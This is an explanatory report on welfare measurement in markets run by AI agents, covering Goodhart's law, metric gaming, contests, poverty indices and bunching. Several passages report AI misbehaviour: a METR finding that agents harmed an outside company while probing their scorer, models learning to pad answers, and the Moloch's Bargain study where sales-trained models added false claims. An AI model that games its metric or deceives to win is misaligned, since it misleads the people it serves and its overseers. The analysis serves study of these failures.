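Their planner counts only local welfare, so she treats payments to the model supplier as losses. In a simpler example that leaves out the effect on other firms, a job is worth $100 to a local customer. A local worker could do it by giving up time worth $20, or a firm could pay $30 to have a model do it, $5 of which covers the supplier's running costs.

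| Who does the job | Local welfare | Global welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Local worker | $80 | $80 |
| AI model | $70 | $95 |

The local planner prefers the worker, while the global planner prefers the model. They disagree about the $25 that the supplier receives above its running costs. They would agree if the supplier charged only $5, and Banerjee and Wang note that local and global accounting coincide when the supplier's price equals its additional costs. Part of the $25 may also pay for the cost of training the model. The supplier has already spent that money when a firm chooses how to do this job, but a supplier that never expected to recover its training costs would have no reason to train the next model.

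If every city subsidised its own workers on this basis, each could turn down work that the model does more cheaply, and the world as a whole would be poorer. A city can answer that its residents won't receive any of the supplier's $25. This is the old objection to the Kaldor-Hicks test, that the winners could compensate the losers but don't. A city that runs a market for local services has a reasonable case for counting only its residents, but a worldwide platform doesn't and should at least calculate the result both ways.

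The border also affects what counts as recovery. A worker who loses her job and finds an equally good one in another city may be no worse off, but she no longer spends her wages in the first city, so the local planner still records a loss.

### People who don't exist yet

Future people can't bid, vote or send an agent, but today's agents may still harm them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) reports that AI assistants pass on Wikipedia's information without sending readers to the site, so the information reaches more people but fewer of them become editors or donors. Human readership is falling, though Wikimedia can't say exactly how fast because it has changed how it identifies bots. If volunteers stop updating articles, readers in 2050 will lose more than today's readers will.

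A designer who counts future people must also decide how much weight to give them. Economists usually discount future costs. A $30 loss in 50 years counts as about $7 today at a discount rate of 3% a year, and about $18 at 1%. A designer who used the 3% rate and expected all the harm to come in 50 years would allow about 930 of the 1,000 trades instead of 700.

One argument for discounting is that $7 invested at 3% would grow to about $30 in 50 years, enough to compensate the person harmed. But this helps her only if somebody invests the money for her. Another argument is that people care less about what happens later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting on that ground "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The fact that people put their own present ahead of their own future doesn't seem a good reason to care less about someone else.

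### If AI systems had welfare

The examples so far have credited everything an AI agent achieves to its principal. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, makes this choice explicit by giving each AI system one of four statuses before trading begins:

- A tool makes no choices of its own and has no welfare.
- A delegate chooses on behalf of a principal, and only the principal's welfare counts.
- An agent, in Perrier's narrower sense, has welfare that counts because it acts as a self-directed participant in the economy.
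- A welfare subject counts for moral reasons such as being conscious, whether or not it makes economic decisions.

Muse and the other shopping agents described earlier would be delegates. Each delegate has a link to the being whose welfare it ultimately serves. If a shopper's agent hires another agent to search for suitcases, both serve the shopper, and her gain counts only once.

A delegate may pursue something slightly different from its principal's welfare. Perrier defines the divergence as D = U − W, where U is the value the delegate assigns to an option and W is the option's value to the principal. If D is never more than $5 in either direction, the delegate's choice leaves the principal at most $10 worse off than her best option would. Rosa, for example, would gain $60 from the Plaza and $50 from the Garden. An agent that undervalued the Plaza by $5 and overvalued the Garden by $5 would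 rate both at $55 and might book the Garden, leaving her $10 worse off. This calculation requires U and W to be on the same scale, and the designer usually observes neither.

Perrier then proves a version of the first welfare theorem. It requires, among other things, that somebody correct these divergences and that nobody change other people's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing rules against it. The second condition covers an externality that can harm a market's own customers. For example, a company might sell an assistant cheaply and use it to make people want things they otherwise wouldn't. Perrier suggests a corrective price as one remedy, but the harm from manipulating someone's preferences is much harder to put a price on than bandwidth use.

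Even when the theorem's conditions hold, the market outcome is efficient only for the beings whose welfare the analysis counts. Suppose 100 agents negotiate all night to save each of their principals a dollar. This may be efficient if the agents are just delegates, but not if the work harms them and their welfare counts. The theorem doesn't determine whose welfare should count, and Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system has welfare.

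Because software is easy to copy, counting AI welfare would also raise a problem of numbers, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If each of the 1,000 trades involved 10,000 copies of an agent and each copy gained the equivalent of one cent, the copies would add $100 to the value of every trade. All 1,000 would then pass under the utilitarian sum, including those that bring people almost nothing. If each copy lost a cent instead, all of them would fail.

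Nobody can currently measure such a small gain or loss, or tell whether it exists, and an operator could create more copies to get the total it wanted. A designer who takes the possibility seriously might therefore limit how people may treat these systems instead of adding an invented number to the sum. She could, for example, prohibit training an agent with signals that would amount to severe pain if it could feel them, without having to decide how many copies equal one person.

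## Why metric and welfare come apart when many agents pursue the metric

Once a designer has decided whose welfare counts, she still has to measure it through a proxy, such as guests' ratings or the number of completed orders. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism involves anyone whose aims differ from the designer's.

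### Four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional Goodhart happens because proxies contain errors. Suppose a market ranks hotels by guest ratings. A rating depends partly on how good the hotel is and partly on luck, such as the weather when the reviewers stayed. The hotel with the highest rating is probably good, but it has probably been lucky too, so its next guests will on average like it less than the rating suggests.

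*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to correct, because the designer can lower each score according to how unreliable it is. Suppose hotels' true quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A hotel with four reviews scores 2, but its error variance is 3, so the best estimate of its quality is 2 × 1/(1 + 3), or 0.5. A hotel with hundreds of reviews scores only 1, but its error variance is 0.25, so the best estimate is 1 × 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, which puts it ahead of the first hotel.

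Extremal Goodhart happens when someone pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it worked. Among ordinary shops, a lower price for the same suitcase means a better deal, but an agent that searches the whole internet for the lowest price may find one for $9 that is counterfeit or doesn't exist. A simpler case is fitting a straight line to a curve. If a shopper gains 5n − 0.1n² dollars from comparing n offers, the first few are worth about $5 each. A designer who extrapolates to 50 offers would expect a gain of $250, but the gain is zero.

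Causal Goodhart happens when the designer changes the proxy without changing whatever linked it to welfare. Good products may have long descriptions because careful sellers put effort into both. If the market requires descriptions of at least 500 words, the descriptions get longer but the products stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training, in which a model learns to write longer answers because length used to be associated with quality. A designer who understands the link perfectly can still break it, as when a market sends every traveller to the quietest hotel and makes it noisy.

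In adversarial Goodhart, other people or their agents act on the proxy for their own reasons. Suppose a product's score is its value to customers plus X, where X is anything that raises the score without helping customers, such as flattering photographs. A seller who earns $20 on one suitcase and $40 on another spends his time photographing the second. When the designer promotes the products with the highest scores, she now also promotes the ones with the highest margins, although scores and margins were unrelated before.

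The designer can make this worse by paying agents to raise the proxy. Economists call the result a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. If a market pays a bonus for each completed order, sellers may ship a suitcase and its strap as two orders.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial effects out of its predictions because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately. Four years later, agents in an OpenAI evaluation harmed an outside company while trying to understand how their scorer worked, the research nonprofit METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

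### The best of a thousand

We can calculate how much regressional Goodhart matters when an agent searches through many products. Suppose the products' welfare follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The metric is welfare plus an independent error with the same distribution, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top product of 1,000 scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Welfare and error contribute equally to a high score on average, so that product's welfare averages about 2.3.

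| Products searched | Top score | Welfare of the top scorer | Welfare of the best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider search makes the score overstate the shopper's gain by more, but the shopper still gets a better product. Results that fall short of the score are therefore not a reason to stop searching. The designer makes a mistake only if she reports 4.6 as the shopper's gain or pays more for the wider search than the additional welfare is worth.

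### When large errors are common

This reassuring result depends on how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome can be quite different when errors have a heavy tail, which makes very large ones much more common.

Suppose one product is worth 1 to customers and another is worth 0, and the market accepts any product that scores above a threshold. The table shows how many times more likely the market is to accept the good product than the bad one. It compares normally distributed errors in the score with errors that follow a power law, in which the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x^2.5.

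| Threshold | Normal errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 1.3 |

To score above 10, the good product needs an error above 9 and the bad one needs an error above 10. If errors are normal, an error above 10 is thousands of times rarer than one above 9, so a strict threshold filters out bad products very effectively. If errors follow the power law, the two are almost equally common, so passing the threshold is only weak evidence that a product is good.

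Among the products that pass, a higher score can even go with lower welfare. Under this power law, errors larger than x average 1.67x, so a bad product that passes a threshold of 10 scores 16.7 on average. A good product passes with any error above 9. Those errors average 15, which gives it an average score of 16. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that as the threshold rises, the average welfare of accepted products first increases and then falls back to what the designer would get by choosing at random.

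Ordinary data may not reveal this. By one estimate, even with a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But these figures assume heavy-tailed errors in the metric, and the opposite can happen when welfare has the heavier tail. If a few matches are enormously valuable and the errors are modest, very high scores mostly identify valuable matches.

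They also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown them. The metric underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The algorithm that scored highest on the metric, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where another algorithm would have scored 56,539.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that errors are unrelated to welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and separate four outcomes of pushing a metric ever higher:

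- With no Goodhart effect, the metric stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- With a benign effect, the metric becomes uninformative among the top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- With a weak effect, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- With a strong effect, the goal falls to its minimum.

These definitions show why a designer shouldn't judge a metric only by its correlation with welfare among the top scorers. In the example with normal errors, that correlation shrinks towards zero as she selects more strictly, but the effect is benign because the average welfare of what she selects keeps rising.

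Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the effect stays benign for normally distributed goals and errors, even if the two are related, as long as the goal varies more than the error. The relation changes only how much of a high score reflects welfare. If welfare has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, that share is 80% when they are independent. If their covariance is 0.25, which means the metric overstates how good the best products are, the share falls to about 71%.

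In another example, where the effect is strong, the worst products tend to have the largest errors. Welfare averages 1 across all products but only about 0.01 among those that score above 10. With a somewhat lighter tail, that second average falls to 0.001, so here a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. A designer therefore needs to know which products have large errors as well as how common such errors are. In a real market, sellers of worthless goods may have the most to gain from an inflated score.

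### Paying for the metric

The errors described so far exist before anyone uses the metric, but agents can also create errors on purpose if the market rewards them for it. Suppose the market pays each agent r for every unit of a metric. The agent can produce a unit through real effort, which is worth 1 to other people, or through gaming, which is worth nothing to them. It chooses an amount of effort e, which costs e²/2, and an amount of gaming g, which costs cg²/2. A low c means gaming is easy.

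The agent maximises r(e + g) − e²/2 − cg²/2. It increases each activity until another unit costs as much as the reward, so e = r and g = r/c. The reward itself only moves money from one party to another. Welfare is therefore the value of the effort minus the cost of both activities:

e − e²/2 − cg²/2 = r − r²/2 − r²/(2c).

This is largest when 1 − r − r/c = 0, which gives r = c/(1 + c). If gaming were impossible, the designer would set r to 1 and pay agents the full value of their effort, but she should pay less as gaming gets easier.

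| Cost of gaming (c) | Best reward | Welfare at the best reward | Welfare at a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.045 | −4.5 |

When c is 0.1, raising the reward from 0.09 to 1 increases the metric from 1 to 11 and reduces welfare from 0.045 to −4.5. Real effort also rises, from 0.09 to 1. A designer who audited real effort would find that it had grown in proportion to the metric, but she would miss the 5 units of cost that each agent incurs by gaming.

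Better agents can cause the same problem without a rule change. Suppose a designer sets the reward at 0.5, which is ideal when c is 1. If new software then lowers c to 0.1, the metric rises from 1 to 5.5 while welfare falls from 0.25 to about −0.88.

Gaming also spoils comparisons between agents. Suppose the reward is 1 and one agent has a c of 10 while another has a c of 0.1. Both put in 1 unit of real effort, but the first scores 1.1 and the second scores 11. Ranking them by the metric only identifies the one that can game it more cheaply. The better gamer also earns ten times as much after costs (5.5 against 0.55), so if agents can enter and leave freely, agents like it will probably become more common.

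These losses are so large partly because the model sets no limit on gaming. If an agent could fake at most 1 unit, then with a reward of 1 and a c of 0.1 it would spend only 0.05 on gaming, and welfare would be 0.45. The market would pay for 2 units of work and get 1, but most of the overpayment would be a transfer, not a waste of resources. The market might have to fund it through fees, though, which would prevent some trades. The harm from faked payments also depends on how much they cost to fake and who funds the reward.

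### What several optimisers add

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the analysis to several agents that each pursue their own metric. It examines cases where an agent that could otherwise do well harms its own goal because of what other agents do, which can happen without anyone intending it.

In accidental steering, agents jointly push a market into a state that none of them anticipated. Suppose 100 agents are each booking a room for a different traveller in a town with 150 rooms. Holding a second room while deciding is harmless if at most 50 agents do it. If all of them try, the first 75 take two rooms each, and the other 25 travellers find the town full although it has enough rooms for everyone.

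Manheim's market example is a biology book on Amazon whose price two simple pricing programs drove up to tens of millions of dollars. If, for example, one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the rival always charges 25% more than the first, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. A $50 book then passes $1 million after 47 rounds. Either rule could work well enough against a competitor whose price stayed fixed.

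A coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, for example by spending so much to obtain a resource that they have little left for using it. Researchers who all want science to advance can spend much of their time writing competing grant applications.

Adversarial optimisation requires one agent to understand how another makes decisions. Some electricity grids use software that sets prices and output according to published criteria. The energy company Enron timed maintenance so that this software would set prices in its favour, which Manheim says was legal. He expects simple agents to be easy targets for agents that can model them accurately.

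Agents can also corrupt the information that others learn from. They can post fake reviews, or place orders on a stock exchange only to mislead other traders and then quickly cancel them. True information can mislead just as much if somebody filters it. If a hotel asks only satisfied guests to leave reviews, the average rating may be far too high even though every review is genuine.

Manheim's last category, goal co-option, applies when an opponent controls the system an agent runs on or relies on, and can therefore change the agent's objective, data or output. A shopper who uses a platform's own agent takes this risk.

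In 2018, Manheim thought such failures had caused little disruption, largely because agents were still rudimentary. He also observed that making an agent less aggressive does not stop other agents from exploiting it.

### Competing for a fixed prize

One of Manheim's models of coordination failure divides a resource among agents in proportion to what each spends on getting it. In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock analysed the same rule as a contest. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. If one rival spends x and the others spend S in total, it wins with probability x/(x + S), so its expected profit is

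Vx/(x + S) − x.

Another dollar is worth spending as long as VS/(x + S)² is greater than 1, so each rival stops where it equals 1. If all n rivals spend the same amount, S is (n − 1)x, which gives x = V(n − 1)/n² for each rival and V(n − 1)/n in total.

| Rivals for a $1,000 prize | Each spends | All spend | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $500 | $250 |
| 10 | $90 | $900 | $10 |
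| 1,000 | $1.00 | $999 | $0.001 |

With 1,000 rivals, each can sensibly spend slightly less than a dollar for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, but together they spend 99.9% of the prize's value. Agents make such crowded contests more likely by reducing the effort of entering, as with job applications.

Whether the spending is waste depends on what it buys. Suppose 1,000 sellers each spend a dollar persuading the same customer, who would have bought from one of them anyway. Their efforts affect only who makes the sale, and they use up nearly $1,000 of resources. If the sellers instead bid that money for a prominent position, it is a transfer to the operator, who can spend it on something else.

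Spending can also benefit customers directly, for instance when sellers compete by improving their products. If each dollar creates v dollars of benefit, the $999 produces a net gain when v is above 1 (about $500 at v = 1.5) and a net loss when v is below 1 (about $600 at v = 0.4). Even useful work may be worth little if only the winner's work gets used, as when a family invites 1,000 detailed designs for its kitchen and builds one.

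The result also assumes equal rivals. If one of two rivals can compete at a quarter of the other's cost, together they spend 32% of the prize instead of 50%, because the weaker one has less reason to try. So giving everybody an equally good agent, which some have proposed for fairness, could increase the waste in this kind of contest. If the highest spender always wins, even two equal rivals spend the whole prize on average.

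### Models trained to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from competition for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people said which they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, using a different biography for each.

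One training method taught the model to imitate the more popular message. A second method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages for 1,024 new items in each task for problems such as claims that contradicted the product description. The table shows how often GPT-4o found such problems before and after training with text feedback.

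| Problem | Qwen before, after | Llama before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91%, 1.27% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70%, 7.23% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69%, 29.87% | 23.02%, 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66%, 4.79% | 7.78%, 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60%, 1.86% | 0.98%, 1.37% |

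The problems became more frequent in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the number of deaths from at least 78 to 80.

Training also made the messages more successful. After text feedback, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time. El and Zou also asked real people which description would make them more likely to buy, and the trained model's was chosen in 520 of 925 comparisons.

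But these win rates come from head-to-head contests, in which one seller's gain is another's loss. If both sellers train their models, each wins half the time again, and customers receive more false claims than before. El and Zou call trading honesty for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain", after an essay that uses the ancient god Moloch as a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

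The headline figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 percentage points with imitation, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7% in relative terms. Text feedback produced a gain of 5.9 points and raised misrepresentation by 14.0%. That 14.0% amounts to about three additional pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to explain by chance.

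The link between winning and lying isn't consistent either. Qwen barely improved at selling, but its pitches contained more false claims. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic traits, the models again became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

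A simulated customer also never receives the watch case. Real customers could return it after finding that it isn't silicone, or check the claim elsewhere, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the problem. The experiment may be more realistic for markets in which AI agents do the buying, because sellers would then be competing to persuade a language model. Even there, the buyers' agents could learn from returns and complaints which sellers to avoid.

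### Bids that exploited an electricity market

In its electricity trading between 2010 and 2012, JPMorgan exploited a market's software for real money. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States, describes the case in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). JPMorgan admitted the facts about its bids and payments but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the rules.

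In California, power plants submit bids, and the grid operator's software chooses which plants to run the next day. Plants normally receive the market price. If that price is below a chosen plant's bid, the operator pays the difference. For example, a plant that bid $50 per megawatt-hour when the market price was $30 gets another $20. The rule protects plants from losing money when the operator needs them. But the payment is based on a plant's bid rather than its actual costs, so a plant can earn more by bidding higher, as long as the software accepts the bid.

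JPMorgan controlled some old gas-fired plants that usually cost too much to compete. A plant can't run reliably below a certain output, and its operator submits one price for this minimum and another for anything above it. At one plant, JPMorgan bid about $90 per megawatt-hour for the first 91 megawatt-hours, twice the estimated cost and the most the rules allowed. It bid minus $30 for additional electricity, offering to pay the grid to take it.

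The negative bids made the package look cheap. If the plant offered another 100 megawatt-hours at minus $30, for instance, the average for all 191 would be about $27, slightly below the usual market price of $30 to $35. The software then committed to using the plant. On the day, JPMorgan bid again, slightly above the current price, and the software often cut the plant back to its minimum output. JPMorgan therefore supplied little of the cheap electricity and collected $90 for the expensive part.

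From September 2010 to March 2011, two plants earned $21.9 million at market prices and spent $29.5 million on gas and other operating costs. JPMorgan also received $34.6 million in compensation, which turned a $7.6 million loss into a $27 million profit before rent. A spreadsheet given to its executives projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the strategy worked at all its Californian plants.

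As in the gaming model, only part of this money was waste. The $7.6 million is a rough estimate of that part, because the plants' fuel and other inputs cost that much more than their electricity was worth at market prices. The other $27 million was mostly a transfer to JPMorgan from whoever paid for the compensation. FERC's enforcement staff also concluded that the bids displaced other power plants and distorted market prices, so the full cost may have been higher.

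The software could not distinguish a cheap plant from an expensive one with a cleverly divided bid. FERC's staff found that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to it. They also found that JPMorgan could usually predict the software's decisions because it tested its strategies and studied the daily reports of what the software had accepted. An AI agent could learn the same way, and probably much faster in a market that clears every few seconds instead of once a day.

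Changing the rules did not end the problem immediately. FERC approved all five rule changes that the grid operators in California and the Midwest requested in response to JPMorgan's bids. JPMorgan used 12 strategies and started ten of them while FERC's staff were investigating. One worked because the software planned each day separately and a power plant can't shut down instantly. JPMorgan bid low for the last hours of one day so that the plant would be running at midnight, then asked $999 per megawatt-hour for the first two hours of the next day. The software had to keep buying while the plant slowed down, although the market price was about $12.

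In the settlement, JPMorgan agreed to pay a penalty of $285 million and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits.

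## Distributional targets, thresholds and bunching

JPMorgan made its money partly by bidding right up to a limit in the rules. Other participants also have reason to position themselves right next to a threshold where their treatment changes. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off often creates such a threshold. For example, she might set a floor at a gain of $20 a week and track how many principals fall below it.

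### Four indicators and five principals

Suppose five principals gain $4, $9, $19, $40 and $60 a week from a market, and the floor is $20. The simplest indicator is the share of principals below the floor, which is 60%. The principal who gains $4 and the one who gains $19 count equally toward it.

The average shortfall measures how far people fall below the floor. Three of the five people fall below the $20 floor, by $16, $11 and $1, or 0.80, 0.55 and 0.05 as fractions of the floor. The other two count as zero, so the average over all five is 0.28. The squared shortfall index squares each fraction before averaging, which gives large shortfalls more weight. Here it is 0.189.

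These three indicators belong to one family, which Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984) introduced in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*. Its formula is

P = (1/N) Σ ((z − x)/z)^a,

where z is the floor, N is the number of people, and the sum runs over everyone whose gain x is below the floor. Setting a to 0 gives the share, 1 the average shortfall and 2 the squared index. The World Bank guide *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* compares a to the parameter in Atkinson's family, because a higher value shows more aversion to inequality among the poor.

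"Decomposable" means that the index for everyone is an average of the indexes for each group, weighted by group size. If the two poorest principals use a free agent and the other three pay for a better one, the squared index is 0.471 for the first group and 0.001 for the second, so the designer can see that the severe shortfalls are among the free users.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all five people. It is the average difference in gain between two people drawn at random (possibly the same person twice), divided by twice the average gain. Here that is $22.88 / $52.80, or 0.433. Like the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, it sets no minimum gain, so it can be zero even when everyone is badly off.

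The table shows what happens to the indicators after two changes to the original list.

| | Share below $20 | Average shortfall | Squared shortfall | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 60% | 0.28 | 0.189 | 0.433 |
| $1 moves from the poorest to the third | 40% | 0.28 | 0.205 | 0.439 |
| The $60 principal splits into three $20 accounts | 43% | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.284 |

Moving a dollar from the poorest person to the third person brings the third person to exactly $20, so the share of people below $20 falls by a third. The average shortfall doesn't change, and only the squared index and the Gini coefficient get worse.

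Splitting the account improves all four indicators, although nobody's circumstances have changed. There are now seven accounts, and the three new ones are at the floor, so they lower the average shortfall. Totals are harder to game this way than averages. Three people are still below the floor, and their shortfalls still add up to $28.

But measuring the total shortfall doesn't help if someone splits an account to get support. Suppose the market pays $8 a week to each account below the floor. The $60 principal can divide her gains among four accounts of $15 and collect $32 a week. Seven of the market's eight accounts would then be below the floor, and the total shortfall would rise to $48.

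### Helping whoever is nearest the line

Suppose the designer has $12 a week to spend on raising people's gains. If she minimises the share of people below the floor, she gives $1 to the person at $19 and $11 to the person at $9. The share falls to 20%, and the person at $4 gets nothing. If she minimises the squared index, she gives $8.50 to the person at $4 and $3.50 to the person at $9, which brings both to $12.50. The share stays at 60%, but the squared index is 0.057, against 0.128 under the first plan. The average shortfall is 0.16 under both plans.

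American schools faced a similar choice under the No Child Left Behind Act, which judged them largely by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. In a 2010 study of Chicago schools, the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared fifth-grade pupils who took the state test in 2002, when results began to count under the law, with those who took it in 2001. To compare similar pupils, they sorted them into ten groups by their third-grade scores.

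Reading and maths scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils, who had little chance of passing, did no better than before, and the evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. An earlier Chicago reform, from 1996, had produced a similar pattern. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the level of the pass mark affects which pupils get teachers' attention.

They inferred this from test scores and didn't observe how teachers divided their time. Research elsewhere has reached mixed conclusions about which pupils gain. Still, the Chicago results are what we would expect if schools respond to a share, and they could arise without anyone cheating.

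### Kinks and notches

A threshold can also affect what participants pay. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the payment schedule changes, from notches, where its level jumps.

If a market charges sellers 5% on the first $1,000 of monthly sales and 15% on anything above that, its fee schedule has a kink at $1,000. A seller who goes from $1,000 to $1,001 keeps 85 cents of the last dollar instead of 95. If the market instead charges 15% on all sales once they exceed $1,000, the schedule has a notch. A seller with sales of $1,000 keeps $950, while one with sales of $1,001 keeps about $851 and needs sales of about $1,118 to keep $950 again. Economists call the range between $1,000 and $1,118 dominated, because a seller there could sell less and keep more.

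Both schedules should produce bunching, an unusual concentration of sellers at or just below $1,000. To measure it, an economist needs to know how many sellers would have been there without the threshold. The usual procedure estimates this from the sellers further away:

- Count the sellers in narrow ranges of sales, such as $50.
- Set aside the ranges near the threshold, where the rule may have changed behaviour.
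- Fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts and extend it across the gap.
- Subtract the curve from the actual counts to find the excess below the threshold and the missing sellers above it.

The lower edge of the gap is usually visible in the data. For a notch, the economist can find the upper edge by moving it outwards until the number of missing sellers equals the excess. The table gives an invented example for the 15% notch.

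| Monthly sales | Actual sellers | Sellers expected from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| $900 to $950 | 120 | 120 |
| $950 to $1,000 | 230 | 110 |
| $1,000 to $1,050 | 30 | 100 |
| $1,050 to $1,100 | 55 | 90 |
| $1,100 to $1,150 | 65 | 80 |
| $1,150 to $1,200 | 70 | 70 |

The 120 extra sellers just below $1,000 match the 120 missing above it. But 85 sellers remain between $1,000 and $1,100, where no one should want to be. Some may not know the rule, and others can't control their sales that precisely.

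In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, a study of Pakistani income tax records, Kleven and Waseem (2012) developed a way to use such people to estimate how many would move without such frictions. In the example, 85 of an expected 190 sellers stayed in the dominated range, which suggests that about 45% don't respond. If the 120 who moved are 55% of those with a reason to, about 217 would have moved without the frictions. The later version of the study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, found that bunching in Pakistan was large and sharp, but that most taxpayers in dominated ranges did not respond.

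For a kink, the excess can be used to estimate how sensitive people are to the rate. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used it to estimate how reported income responds to taxes. Suppose there are normally 100 sellers per $50 of sales near the threshold, and the kink produces an excess of 40. Those 40 would otherwise have had sales up to $20 above the threshold, so those who cut the most reduced their sales by 2%. At the threshold, the amount they keep from another dollar of sales falls from 95 to 85 cents, or about 11%. Dividing 2 by 11 gives an elasticity of about 0.18, meaning that a 1% fall in what sellers keep from another dollar reduces their sales by about 0.18%.

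### Real behaviour or reporting

We can't tell from a spike in the data whether sellers sold less or only reported less. A seller can stay under $1,000 by closing his shop for the last two days of the month, leaving some sales out of his records, or moving some to his brother's account. The estimate of 120 sellers would be the same in each case.

Knowing who can control the records helps in interpreting bunching. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed, who report their own income. Employers report their employees' wages. He showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain this pattern. He also found bunching where income tax begins, but at no other kink in the tax schedule.

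Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, used bunching to measure tax evasion. Companies in Pakistan pay either a profit tax or a turnover tax, whichever is larger. A company can reduce its profit tax by exaggerating its costs, but this doesn't reduce its turnover tax. From the bunching at the point where one tax replaces the other, they estimated that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

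The estimate is only as accurate as the curve, which may not account for people gathering at $1,000 simply because it is a round number. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that many real spikes are also spread out around the threshold, which makes it harder to say where the gap begins. Marx (2018) shows in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* that the standard method overestimated bunching among charities, and that estimates can be biased when this year's figure depends on last year's or when a threshold makes some participants drop out.

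If agents act for the sellers, even a correct estimate of real behaviour isn't an estimate of welfare. An agent's choice may already have been wrong for the seller, and a cut in sales may correct it or make it worse, as with the agents that set people's working hours.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

From 2004, English hospitals had to treat and then admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the required share to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment hospitals received for treating a patient.

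Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Very many patients left just before the four-hour mark. Without comparable records from before the target, they estimated how long patients would have stayed in its absence by fitting a curve like the one described above, leaving out stays between 180 and 400 minutes. The target led patients in that range to leave 21 minutes earlier on average. Patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours, but left before then because of the target, left 59 minutes earlier on average.

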